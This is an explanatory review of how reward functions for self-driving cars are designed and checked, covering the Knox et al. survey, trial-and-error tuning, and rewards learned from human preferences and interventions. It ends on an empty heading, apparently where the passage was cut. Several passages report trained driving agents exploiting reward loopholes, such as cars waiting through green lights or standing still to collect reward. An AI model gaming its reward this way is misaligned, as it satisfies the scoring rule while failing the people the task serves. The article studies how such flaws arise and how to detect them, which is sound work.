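Designers of rewards for self-driving cars have to weigh many properties against each other, including speed, collisions, comfort and the law. Anyone can test the weights without training a car, by comparing the total reward for a good trip with the total for a bad one. Knox and colleagues did this for reward functions from published research on reinforcement learning for driving.

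They collected 19 papers, including every one they could find in leading robotics and machine-learning venues and some from respected venues on autonomous driving. They arbitrarily chose ten for closer study and wrote to their researchers to fill in missing details. They then developed eight checks that apply to any reward, regardless of the learning algorithm.

| Check | What counts as a failure | What the survey found |
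|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward includes hints about how to drive, without a guarantee that they are harmless | 13 of 19 papers clearly used shaping |
| Wrong preferences | A trip that people agree is worse has a higher return | 7 of the 9 rewards tested |
| Risk tolerance | The return favours driving at a crash rate people would not accept | Both of the other rewards tested |
| Learnable loopholes | Trained agents behave badly in a way that the reward encourages | One mild case |
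| Missing attributes | The reward omits an outcome people want | No count; the example is passengers' experience |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count; the example is a collision penalty that overlaps with repair costs |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer tunes the reward until the agent performs well | All 8 research teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper leaves out part of the learning problem | 9 of 10 papers |

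A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a fault. Failing any of the other four is only a warning. For example, a reward with an incomplete description might still be good.

### Hints about how to drive

The 13 papers with shaping used penalties for leaving the centre of the lane, changing lanes or steering anywhere but straight ahead, and bonuses for overtaking. Two more papers were borderline. One rewarded keeping to the right, which is a legal duty in some US states.

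Good drivers usually do what these rewards encourage, such as staying in their lane, but not always. A penalty for changing lanes also applies when a car moves over to give an erratic pedestrian more room. Outcomes that matter in themselves can also conflict, for example when a driver burns extra fuel to accelerate out of danger. With the right weights, burning the fuel improves the trip as a whole, but sacrificing safety for better lane-keeping does not, because lane-keeping is only a means to safe driving.

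Knox and colleagues closely studied ten papers, including eight of these 13. None of the eight separated the shaping reward from the task reward or discussed policy invariance. Without a separate task reward, readers can't tell which best policies the shaping was supposed to preserve. Only two of the eight acknowledged using shaping, and only one of those, on a car-racing game, discussed its drawbacks. The game's reward favoured the middle of the track, so the car stayed there even when another line would have been better.

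Only three of the eight papers reported the return their agents achieved. The others used different performance measures, which makes it hard to tell whether frequent collisions came from incomplete learning or from the reward itself.

### A crash halfway or a parked car

Knox and colleagues tested the rewards by comparing a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. They assumed everyone affected would rather the car stayed parked. One of the ten tasks had no collisions, so they estimated returns for the other nine, using typical speeds and a 1 km route where a task's paper gave no distance.

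| What the reward mainly depends on | Crash halfway | Parked | Safe arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance covered, in the CARLA simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Speed, at a roundabout | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Speed, with penalties of 100 for collisions and leaving the lane | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Speed, in a racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Speed and overtaking, on a highway | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
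| Keeping to a planned speed and away from other cars | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Keeping to a desired speed, position and heading | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Crossing an intersection quickly | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving quickly and smoothly through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

Only the last two rewards score parking higher than the crash. Most of the others give points for speed or distance at every step, and the penalty for a collision is small by comparison. Under the rewards with a penalty of 100, a car driving at 60 km/h earns 60 points every tenth of a second, so a sixth of a second of driving offsets the penalty for hitting a pedestrian. The CARLA reward multiplies collision damage by 0.00002, so a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress offsets total damage.

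The main problem with the reward for keeping to a planned speed is its low return for parking. A parked car loses thousands of points for being slower than planned.

The survey added up rewards without discounting, although nearly all the papers used discounting in training. Discounting would not have helped much, because with γ = 0.99 and ten steps per second, a penalty 30 seconds away shrinks to about 5% of its size. There is a stronger case for excluding the racing game, which would leave six failures out of eight, since Knox and colleagues themselves say that real-world safety standards don't apply to it.

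All nine rewards score a safe arrival above a crash, so a car that can always arrive safely gains nothing by crashing. Whether a reward scores crashing above or below parking matters when a safe arrival isn't certain, as in heavy snow, when some human drivers stay at home.

### How many crashes does a reward accept?

A real car rarely chooses between parking and a certain crash. It usually takes a small risk on each trip, so Knox and colleagues worked out how much risk each reward would accept. By the continuity condition, some risk of a crash makes driving exactly as good as parking. Writing G for the return and p for the probability of arriving safely, this indifference point is the value of p for which

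p × G(arrive) + (1 − p) × G(crash) = G(park)

Suppose parking is worth 0, arriving 100 and crashing −100. Driving is then worth the same as parking when p, the probability of arriving safely, is 0.5, or one safe trip for every crash. If trips are 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, the car covers 10 km on the safe trip and 5 km on the other, or 15 km per crash. Under this reward, driving is better than parking whenever the car crashes less than once every 15 km.

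The same reasoning gives a general formula. A crash loses G(park) − G(crash) compared with parking, and a safe trip gains G(arrive) − G(park). Dividing the loss by the gain gives the number of safe trips needed to make up for one crash:

km per crash = (loss / gain + 0.5) × trip length

If people would accept only one crash per million km, the car must complete 99,999.5 safe 10 km trips for each crash. With arrival still worth 100, the return for a crash has to be −9,999,950, about 100,000 times as large as in the original example. A designer who picks a penalty because it looks large next to the other terms is unlikely to choose one this large.

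For the intersection reward, a crash loses 9.1 and a safe trip gains 1.8. The trips are only 20 metres long, so the indifference point is 0.11 km per crash. For the crowd reward, it is 1.02 km. (The survey's appendix gives −515.71 as the return for that crash, but the reward's formula gives about −2,342, which is also the figure that leads to 1.02 km.)

Knox and colleagues compared these results with human drivers. US law lets 16- and 17-year-olds drive but forbids drunk driving, so they took a drunk driver of that age as a rough lower bound on what society accepts. They estimated this driver's crash rate by multiplying the rate for the age group by 37, the increase in risk at a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08% or more. A car could crash about 2,000 times as often as this driver and still be acceptable under the crowd reward. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than the drunk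 teenager's.

The comparison is rough because the crowd reward's penalty grows with the square of the speed, and the survey calculated the penalty for a car moving at 1.35 metres per second, about walking pace. For a crash at 10 metres per second, the same formula gives an indifference point of about 45 km, which is much stricter but still far below the teenager's roughly 2,000 km.

One way to choose the weights is to give every outcome a dollar value. Knox and colleagues point out that US government agencies put a price on small changes in the risk of death, equivalent to $11.6 million per life in 2020. If a ride is worth $20 to its passenger and adds 100 to the reward, a death would count as −58 million. The average crash would have a smaller penalty because most crashes are not fatal. Other outcomes, such as a passenger's fear when the car brakes late, are harder to price.

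### Would a realistic penalty stop the car from driving?

Designers have a reason to keep collision penalties low. An untrained car crashes constantly, so a severe penalty may teach it to stay parked, where it gets no driving practice. With a return of −9,999,950 for a crash, even a car that crashed once in 1,000 trips would average about −9,900 per trip, far worse than parking. With a return of −100, a car that crashed once in three trips would average about 33, so it would keep driving and could improve.

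Knox and colleagues reply that the collision penalty used to help the car learn can differ from the one that defines good driving. The designer can set the true penalty at the level people want, start training with a much smaller one, and raise it as the car improves. In the 10 km example, driving remains better than parking as long as the penalty is less than 100 times the number of safe trips per crash, so a car that averages 50 safe trips per crash could train with a penalty of nearly 5,000.

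The temporary reduction is a shaping reward, and once it ends the car trains on the true reward alone. Knox and colleagues also suggest starting with a reasonably good policy, so that the car doesn't crash constantly. They did not test either idea, and they leave it to future research to show that such training can work.

If the car is still crashing too often when the penalty reaches its true value, the best policy it has found may be to park. That would be disappointing but right, because people would not want that car on the road. A low penalty hides the problem by making unsafe driving score higher than parking. Some designers leave crashes out of the reward and limit them with a separate constraint.

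### What happens when designers tune the reward by trial and error

Knox and colleagues studied ten papers closely. The research teams behind eight of them described how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They trained a car, watched what it did, changed the terms or weights of the reward, and repeated this until the car drove well enough. This may explain why Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes, because a team that saw its car driving in circles would have changed the reward.

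The survey objects that this process changes the problem to suit the learner. If a designer sets a low collision penalty because one algorithm needs it, the penalty partly reflects that algorithm's weaknesses and not only how bad anyone thinks collisions are. Tuning a separate shaping reward is reasonable, because its purpose is to help the learner. Tuning the task reward is also reasonable if watching the agent has changed the designer's mind about what that reward should measure.

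Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, tested the effects of such tuning in a small grid world where an agent has to stay fed for as many of 200 steps as possible. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not thirsty.

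Researchers trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 versions of a reward and ranked the versions by how long the agents stayed fed. They then changed a training setting, ranked the versions again and compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, near 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a tau of 0.07, and changing the learning rate gave 0.11. It was therefore almost impossible to predict how well a reward would work under one setting from how well it worked under another.

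Many of the 5,196 rewards were probably poor descriptions of the task, which could have made the rankings noisier. But Booth and colleagues also compared Q-learning with three neural-network algorithms on 107 human-written rewards that were correct in at least the easier layouts. The correlations still ranged only from −0.08 to 0.25. One reward scored about 232,000 with one algorithm and 107 with another.

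Next, Booth and colleagues asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, to train the best agent they could in an hour. Participants chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings, and tried about four rewards on average. Of the 22 who tried several and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted. Booth and colleagues counted a participant as having overfitted if one of their earlier rewards did much better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. This definition is generous, because an earlier reward has to do better with only one of the three algorithms, and the comparison ignores the settings the participant had chosen.

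The stronger result is that 53% of the participants submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong in at least some layouts. Their usual mistake was to rate how good each situation was without considering how often the agent could collect that rating. One participant gave 1 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, and −1 for both hungry and thirsty. The best policy under these sensible-sounding ratings is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 at every step. With food nine steps away, the agent would have about a 39% chance of reaching it before becoming thirsty.

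Every available algorithm could learn this task from a reward that only counted the steps when the agent was fed, yet 97% of the participants added shaping. The experiment covers one toy problem, so the percentages may not carry over to driving. But a driving reward has many more than four terms, and its designers can't compute the best policy to check their work.

### A simpler reward and more practice

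More recent driving research gives another example of the ranking of rewards reversing. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) compared their own reward, based on how much of the route the car completes, with that of Roach, an earlier driving agent. Roach's reward adds up several terms, such as how closely the car matches a desired speed, position and heading. They trained cars on each reward with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, and varied the mini-batch size, the amount of experience used for each update. The driving score below is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each infraction.

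| Reward | Driving score with mini-batches of 256 | Driving score with mini-batches of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

A team that tested the Roach and CaRL rewards only with the usual smaller batches would have kept Roach's. With larger batches, cars trained on Roach's reward stood still on many routes, because a stationary car still scored well for position and heading. Larger batches also make it easier to collect experience on many computers at once. The CaRL reward let Jaeger and colleagues train on 300 million samples, 30 times more than earlier work, which raised the score to 64. The best rule-based competitor scored 73, but it received advance information about upcoming hazards.

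Roach's reward also had a loophole. The desired speed at a red light is zero, so a stationary car earned the full reward at every step. Lights in the simulator stay red much longer than green, and some cars learned to wait through the green light for the next red one. The survey suggests testing for such loopholes by calculating the return for the bad behaviour and for the same trip with only that behaviour corrected. If the bad version has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole.

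The CaRL reward for each step is

r = (percentage of the route completed in this step) × (penalty factors) − T

For lesser faults, such as speeding, penalty factors between 0 and 1 reduce the reward. A collision ends the episode, and T then subtracts 1 point. The total reward can't exceed 100, so a car gains nothing by going in circles or waiting at lights. The reward contains no rule-based instructions about the best speed or position, and Jaeger and colleagues give its formula and the reasons for it. The reward therefore does well on the survey's checks for shaping, loopholes and incomplete descriptions.

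This reward fails the preference check because a car that crashes halfway scores 50 − 1 = 49, while a parked car scores 0. On a 1.5 km route, crashing scores higher than parking once the car has driven more than 15 metres. To pass the check, the crash penalty T would have to be above 50. For driving and parking to score equally at one crash per million km, T would have to be about 67 million.

Jaeger and colleagues chose a small penalty T so that an untrained car would not lose reward by starting to drive. They also argue that the best possible trip, a complete route without infractions, is the same under their reward and the driving score. But a car that can't yet drive perfectly has to choose between imperfect trips. If it crashes, it loses the reward for the rest of the route plus 1 point. That loss is 51 points halfway along but only 2 points when 99% of the route is complete, so the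 incentive to avoid a crash almost disappears just before the car arrives.

Rewarding progress in proportion to distance has another drawback, which Knox and colleagues illustrate with two taxi services. One always drops its passengers halfway, while the other completes half its trips and cancels the rest in advance. Both average 50% of the route and so earn the same average reward, but most people would probably choose the service that cancels.

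### One policy trained on many sets of weights

Designers can vary the reward weights during training instead of fixing one set beforehand. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy in a simulator called Gigaflow, where up to 150 road users followed the same policy and learned from each other's behaviour. The reward included terms for reaching a goal, avoiding collisions, staying centred in the lane, obeying lights and stop signs, and limiting acceleration and jerk (sudden changes in acceleration). Each road user received its own random weights for these terms as part of its input, so some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few would drive against traffic.

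After training, an operator can choose the weights to set the driving style without further training. This is close to an approach Knox and colleagues discuss, in which designers combine the different goals only after learning. But someone still has to choose the weights for a car that carries passengers, and the survey's checks apply to that choice. The checks on preferences and risk tolerance have no single answer for Gigaflow because the relative penalty for a collision depends on the weights. The term for staying centred in the lane counts as shaping by the survey's standard, whatever its weight.

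In simulation, the trained policy drove more than 3 million km between incidents on average. This is strong evidence of skill, but it doesn't show that the reward passes the check on risk tolerance, because the indifference point measures how many crashes would be acceptable under the reward rather than how many a skilled driver will have. A car that can avoid crashes without losing much time may learn to do so even if the penalty is small. The size of the penalty matters more when driving safely takes longer, for example when the car has to wait behind a parked van for a clear view.

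Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also found contradictions in the benchmarks they used to evaluate the policy. CARLA penalises running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle. The nuPlan benchmark ignores red lights, penalises hard braking and strongly rewards progress, so running a light can raise a car's score. A reward that matches its benchmark exactly would have the same faults, so the survey's checks are worth applying to benchmarks too.

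Later work on self-play has found more gaps of this kind. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) followed a similar approach on a detailed map of a real city and confirmed that varying the reward weights produced different driving styles. Their policies did worse than Gigaflow's on two benchmarks, partly because of reward hacking at traffic lights (a loophole, in the survey's terms) and because the cars had no incentive to stop at stop signs (a missing attribute).

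*SHRED* (2026) trains drivers, cyclists and pedestrians together but gives each group its own reward, because their goals on the street differ. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained to maximise reward through self-play can drift from human behaviour and fail to coordinate safely with people. For example, a car that has learned to negotiate a junction perfectly with copies of itself may still confuse a human driver.

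### Comparing rewards without training a policy

Some of the survey's checks can be turned into measurements. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced EPIC, a distance between two rewards that ignores potential-based shaping. It first converts each reward R into a standard form:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters stand for randomly chosen states and actions, and E is the average over them. If a designer adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to R, the first term inside the brackets contributes −γΦ(s′) and the second contributes +Φ(s). Together these cancel what the designer added. The remaining terms cancel each other because S and S′ come from the same distribution.

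EPIC then measures the correlation ρ between the two standard forms and converts it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 for perfect agreement to 1 for perfect opposition. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change this distance. If a designer adds shaping to a driving reward using a potential based on how far the car has left to drive, the new reward is at distance 0 from the original, while a bonus for overtaking would generally produce a positive distance. EPIC could therefore help a designer check whether an added term is potential-based. The check requires a separately written task reward, which none of the eight papers with shaping has.

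A small distance between two rewards is only limited reassurance. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* proves a bound on how much an agent can lose under one reward by following the best policy for the other. But *STARC* (2023) proves that EPIC and similar measures are not sound, meaning that a small distance doesn't guarantee a small loss relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) also notes that EPIC can evaluate a learned reward on transitions unlike those in its training data, where its values may be inaccurate.

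EPIC also needs a second reward for comparison, and driving has no agreed reference reward. The trajectory alignment coefficient, from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), compares a reward with a person's judgements instead. The person ranks some trajectories, the same trajectories are ranked by their returns under the reward, and a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties measures how well the two rankings agree. Potential-based shaping doesn't change the coefficient if the trajectories start in the same state and the potential is zero at the end.

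For example, most people would rank a safe arrival first, a parked car second and a crash halfway last. The CaRL reward gives these 100, 0 and 49. It ranks the crash above the parked car but agrees with people on the other two pairs, so the coefficient is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. A reward of 100 for arriving, 0 for parking and −100 for crashing has a coefficient of 1, even though a car that crashes every 15 km would still earn at least as much by driving as by parking.

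The coefficient can detect this fault too, because people can rank distributions over trajectories as well as single trips. Suppose they also consider a car that makes 10 km trips and crashes once every 100 km, and rank it below the parked car but above the certain crash. Its average return per trip is about 81, compared with 0 for parking. The reward's ranking now differs from people's on one of six pairs, and the coefficient falls to (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

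The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient depends heavily on which comparisons the designer chooses. If every trip in the set is equally comfortable, a reward that ignores comfort can still score 1. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* also warns that the coefficient may mislead designers if people's stated preferences don't reflect what they believe. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends the coefficient's use from tuning rewards by hand to learning them.

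## Does a reward learned from people supply what is missing?

The trajectory alignment coefficient uses people's rankings to check a reward that a designer has already written. Developers can also build a reward from such judgements. They show people pairs of trajectories, ask which is better, and fit a function, called a learned human reward, that gives the preferred trajectories higher totals. Someone watching two deliveries may object to a close pass that the designer never thought to penalise, so a learned reward could include properties that the task reward leaves out.

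### Fitting a reward to comparisons

The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which can also estimate the strength of sports teams from the results of their matches. It assumes that each trajectory has a score, and that the further apart two scores are, the more reliably people choose the higher one. Here the score is the trajectory's total learned reward. If trajectories A and B have totals R_A and R_B, then

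P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

Training adjusts the reward function to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = −Σ [μ ln P(A preferred to B) + (1 − μ) ln P(B preferred to A)]

The sum runs over all the comparisons. The label μ is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if they chose B, and 0.5 if they judged the two equally good.

Suppose the learned reward gives the delivery robot's wide route a total of 1 and the direct route a total of 2. The model predicts a 27% chance that a person will prefer the wide route. If the person does choose it, the loss is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31. Training then raises the reward for what happens on the wide route and lowers it for what happens on the direct one. If the totals become 2 and 1, the predicted probability rises to 73% and the loss falls to 0.31.

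If many people compare the same two routes and 80% choose the wide one, the loss is smallest when the wide route's reward total exceeds the other's by ln(80/20), or about 1.39. This gap reflects how consistently people choose, not how much the choice matters to them. For example, a slightly smoother turn that everyone notices can produce a larger gap than a dangerous pass that a fifth of the raters overlook.

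A learned reward can add different amounts to two routes between the same points, which potential-based shaping cannot do. It can therefore reward a property that the task reward omits, but it can also harm delivery if raters favour something that gets in the way. Suppose the developer multiplies the learned reward by a weight λ and adds it to the task reward. The wide route scores 2 less on the task reward and 1.39 more on the learned reward, so the robot switches to it only if 1.39λ is greater than 2, or λ is above about 1.44. Choosing λ is hard because the learned reward has no natural scale.

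Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled this approach up to neural networks, simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and took three to five seconds to compare each pair. Their answers trained the reward function while the agent trained on it, so new clips showed the agent's latest behaviour. The model allowed for a 10% chance that a contractor answered at random, so it never predicted a choice with more than 95% confidence. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which has no obvious reward function.

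On some tasks, agents trained on human feedback scored higher on the true reward than agents trained on that reward directly. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the feedback may have provided a better-shaped reward. A learned reward can therefore improve an agent's results by making the existing task easier to learn, without adding any requirement to it.

### A human reward for an off-road robot

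Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, added a learned human reward to a shaped one. Their simulated robot had to cross off-road terrain to a goal without hitting obstacles. The environment reward gave a large bonus for arriving and large penalties for collisions and for leaving the area. It also had shaping terms for progress towards the goal, distance from obstacles and smooth control. At each step, the robot trained on

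total reward = environment reward + λ × learned human reward

The human reward came from 350 comparisons between pairs of trips with the same start, goal and obstacles. People chose one trip from each pair and selected labels for their reasons, such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness". A small neural network learned to predict both the choice and the reasons. The reason labels affected the reward only through a layer that the two predictions shared. For example, learning to predict "safe clearance" made that layer more likely to represent clearance, which the reward could then use.

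The researchers also used regularisation, an extra term in the loss that penalised large rewards and sudden changes in reward from one step to the next. They added it because a comparison constrains only each trip's total reward. If one trip of 20 steps should score 2 more than another, the network could add 0.1 to every step, or add 30 to one step and subtract 28 from the next. Both versions predict people's choices equally well, but the second gives the robot misleading feedback on individual moves.

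With λ = 0.2, the share of trips that reached the goal without a collision rose from 67.5% to 77.5%, while the average path length hardly changed (11.02 to 10.92). Nayak and colleagues also trained the human reward in four ways and tested each version at two weights. Each cell in the table shows the result for λ = 0.1, then for λ = 0.2. Clearance is the smallest distance between the robot and an obstacle or unsafe area during a trip.

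| Training of the human reward | Clearance | Success | Share of blind comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 1.82, 1.78 | 66.7%, 65.0% | 33.1%, 23.1% |
| Comparisons and reasons | 1.90, 2.01 | 73.3%, 68.3% | 65.4%, 66.6% |
| Comparisons and regularisation | 1.80, 2.05 | 75.0%, 81.7% | 68.3%, 81.8% |
| Comparisons, reasons and regularisation | 1.99, 2.18 | 78.3%, 73.3% | 67.2%, 80.0% |

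A human reward trained only on comparisons did not help, with scores of 66.7% and 65.0% compared with 67.5% without it. No version at λ = 0.2 matched the headline figure of 77.5%. The full method scored 73.3%, about halfway between the two headline results.

### How much can 30 trips per scene show?

The paper describes 30 trips over four scenes. A success rate of 67.5% is impossible with 30 trips but is exactly 81 out of 120, so there were probably 30 trips in each scene. If so, the main reported gain is from 81 successes to 93. If the trips were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the gain would run from about −1 to 21 percentage points, which just includes zero.

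Trips in the same scene shared the same obstacles, so they were not fully independent. The success rates had standard deviations of 4.2 and 5.7 points between scenes. With 30 trips per scene, chance alone would produce a spread of about 8 points, so the four scenes probably had unusually similar results, which makes the gain look more reliable than it may be. Four scenes are also too few to show how the robot would do on terrain with obstacles arranged differently.

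If the gain is real, it shows that the robot did better at the existing task, since success here means arriving without a collision, which the environment reward already rewarded. The human reward may therefore have helped in the way an ordinary shaping reward does. The effect of regularisation supports this reading. Regularisation contains no information about what people want, yet adding it to the comparisons raised success from 65.0% to 81.7% at λ = 0.2. It may have worked by spreading the reward more evenly over each trip, so that the robot could learn from it.

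Better clearance would be stronger evidence that the human reward had added something. At λ = 0.2, the robot's clearance from obstacles was 2.18 with the full method and 1.78 with comparisons alone. However, the paper gives no clearance figure for the robot trained without human reward. It shows example trips in which that robot passes much closer to an obstacle, but a few examples can't establish an average. Clearance doesn't explain the success rates either, since at λ = 0.1 regularisation raised success by about 8 points while clearance fell slightly.

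The blind comparisons have a similar gap. Three annotators chose between pairs of trips without knowing which policy had produced them. At λ = 0.1, the last three versions in the table won an average of 67.0% of their comparisons, and the first version won 33.1%, almost exactly the remainder. The figures for λ = 0.2 nearly fit the same pattern. The annotators therefore seem to have compared each of the last three versions with the first, which was trained only on comparisons. They clearly preferred the improved versions, but these results don't show whether they would also have preferred them to the robot with no human reward.

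The environment reward already had terms for clearance and smoothness, so at most the human reward corrected terms that were too weak. The designers could have tested this by training another robot with a heavier penalty for approaching obstacles and no human reward. If that robot had done equally well, the 350 comparisons would have been an indirect way of adjusting a weight.

The human reward also depended only on features that the designers had chosen, such as progress, distance to the goal and distance to the nearest obstacle. Raters might dislike a trip for some other reason, but the network could only link their dislike to these features. If the delivery robot's features leave out the position of the person in the corridor, no number of comparisons can teach the robot to keep its distance from that person.

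### Judging a drone's aerobatics

Acrobatic flight is a better test of missing properties, because much of what people admire in it is hard to write down. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) trained a small drone to fly repeated vertical loops. Their hand-built reward increased with speed along a circle and included penalties for drifting out of the plane of the loop and for rapidly changing commands.

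One person compared pairs of 1.25-second simulated clips until there were 1,000 usable labels. Excluding 76 ties, the hand-built reward agreed with this person on 561 of 924 pairs (60.7%), compared with about 50% expected by chance. The same person had designed the reward, so the disagreement did not come from a misunderstanding of the task.

Merk and colleagues conclude that hand-built rewards fail to capture qualities such as timing and visual impression. That is plausible, but the low figure of 60.7% has at least two other possible causes. The training method picked some pairs because its reward models disagreed on them, and many of these were probably hard to judge. The annotator may also have been inconsistent. Showing the annotator some pairs twice would have measured this. Without that check, it is unclear how much higher even a perfect reward could have scored.

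The study's new method, called REC, takes account of how certain the learned reward is. It trains five reward models and treats the spread of their predictions as uncertainty. If clip A has an average total of μ_A with a standard deviation of σ_A, and likewise for B, the predicted preference is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If A leads by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the probability is 92%. If both are 2, it drops to 64%. REC also gives the drone a bonus for visiting states where the five models disagree, so that people can resolve the disagreement with later judgements.

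The main scores came from synthetic preferences, which a program generated by always choosing the clip with the higher hand-built reward. Each result is an average over three training runs.

| Training signal | Score on the hand-built reward |
|---|---|
| Hand-built reward | 432.4 ± 190.8 |
| Synthetic preferences, REC | 382.4 ± 80.8 |
| Synthetic preferences, earlier method | 238.9 ± 157.5 |

REC recovered 88.4% of the score of direct training, compared with 55.2% for the earlier method. No person made the comparisons, so these percentages measure how well each method reconstructs a known reward from comparisons, not how well it captures what people like. Scores also varied widely between runs, and one intermediate version of REC scored only 153.9.

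The drones trained on the human labels, on synthetic preferences and on the hand-built reward all flew the loops in simulation and then on real hardware, without further training. The researchers also trained a drone to fly a vertical figure of eight from human preferences alone, which shows that comparisons can specify an entire manoeuvre. But the study gives no ratings of the flights by independent observers, so it doesn't show that the drone trained on human labels flew more attractively than the one trained on the hand-built reward.

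Merk and colleagues point out that a person watching the loops can see the shape of the flight path but not how much energy the drone uses or exactly how fast it rotates about each axis. The person's judgement also depends on the camera angle. The hand-built reward penalised rapidly changing commands, which people may be unable to see in a clip. Replacing it with a learned reward could therefore make the flight look more stylish but be harder on the motors.

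### Asking people why

People can prefer a clip for any of several reasons, and the Bradley–Terry model treats them all alike. A choice made because the car went faster and a choice made because it avoided the grass both normally get a label of 1. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) gives safety reasons more weight.

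Their method, DROPJ, trained a car in a simulated racing game without using the game's reward. It first learned a simulator from recordings of earlier drives. A person then drove in this simulator for about five minutes, making some mistakes on purpose, and judged pairs of short clips from those drives. The person marked a clip as safe if the car stayed off the grass. If only one clip in a pair was safe, it was automatically preferred, with a label of 1. If both were safe, the person chose the better one, and the choice got a label of 0.75. If neither was safe, the pair counted as a tie.

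The Bradley–Terry formula relates each label to the difference between the two clips' total rewards. The best fit to a label of 0.75 is a difference of ln 3, or about 1.10. For a label of 1, a larger difference always lowers the loss, so training keeps pushing the totals apart. The learned reward therefore tends to separate safe clips from unsafe ones more strongly than fast clips from slow ones.

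Kazantzidis and colleagues compared DROPJ with two versions that used preferences without justifications, each trained on 500 queries. The car trained with DROPJ spent significantly less time on the grass than either of the others (p = 0.0036 and p = 0.0215). It slowed down for turns, while the other cars often kept going and slid off the road. But it scored significantly lower on the game's own reward than the better-scoring of the other two. Each query took about 7.9 seconds, compared with 7.1 to 7.4 without justifications.

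Plain preferences had no obvious effect on safety, even though the person consistently chose clips on the road over clips on the grass. The learned reward therefore contained the necessary information about grass but gave it too little weight. People's judgements can reflect a property that still has little influence on what the agent does.

These significance tests compared ten drives by the best model of each kind, so they don't show how much the results would vary if someone repeated the labelling and training. It is somewhat reassuring that when a second person labelled all the queries, the resulting car never touched the grass and its score did not differ significantly from that of the first person's car.

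A harder version of the game added potholes and other cars, each with its own label weight. With full weight on grass and 0.95 on potholes, the car almost never left the road but hit more potholes. Swapping the two weights reversed this. Reducing the weight on collisions with other cars made the car hit more potholes too, because the other cars knocked it into potholes.

Justifications help with weighting, but they help less with finding what is missing. The designer has to decide which hazards count before anyone can say whether a clip is safe. A question about grass would not reveal that the car was frightening spectators. The single-hazard version also treats two unsafe clips as equally bad, so the learned reward gets no information about whether brushing the kerb is better than driving deep into the grass.

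### Taking over the controls

People can also correct an agent while it is driving. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, showed a human expert a simulated car's predicted path for the next second. The expert took over if the path led to a crash or off the road. The method then recorded the expert's action as better than the car's proposed action, both in the current state and in the next four predicted states. The car could then learn to avoid the mistake in dangerous states it never reached.

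The method has no reward model. It changes the policy π directly, using the loss

−ln σ(β ln π(a⁺|s) − β ln π(a⁻|s))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and β is a positive constant. This is the Bradley–Terry loss with β times the log-probability of an action in place of a trajectory's total reward. Training makes the expert's action more likely compared with the one the expert rejected. A second term in the loss teaches the car to imitate the expert's driving.

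After 10,000 steps, the car reached its destination in 76% of test drives, compared with 46% for the best of the other methods and 95% for the human expert. The expert was in control for 29% of the training steps, and the experiment took 12 minutes. In tests with a trained policy standing in for the expert, success fell from 81% to 42% without the preference term, so learning from dangerous predicted states seems to account for much of the gain.

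Interventions give more information than comparisons about how to respond when something is about to go wrong. An expert can react to a hazard that no designer listed, if it comes up while they are watching. But 10,000 steps at ten steps per second is only about 17 minutes of driving. Cai and colleagues also assume that the expert always knows the best correction, and they tested the method only in simulation. Applying one correction to several predicted states adds another source of error, because the right action may change as the car moves. Extending the correction beyond four states eventually made the car drive worse.

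This approach also gives developers no separate reward to inspect or combine with a shaped one. The car may have learned to keep clear of other vehicles, but nobody can look up how much clearance is worth compared with arriving on time.

### What a clip leaves out

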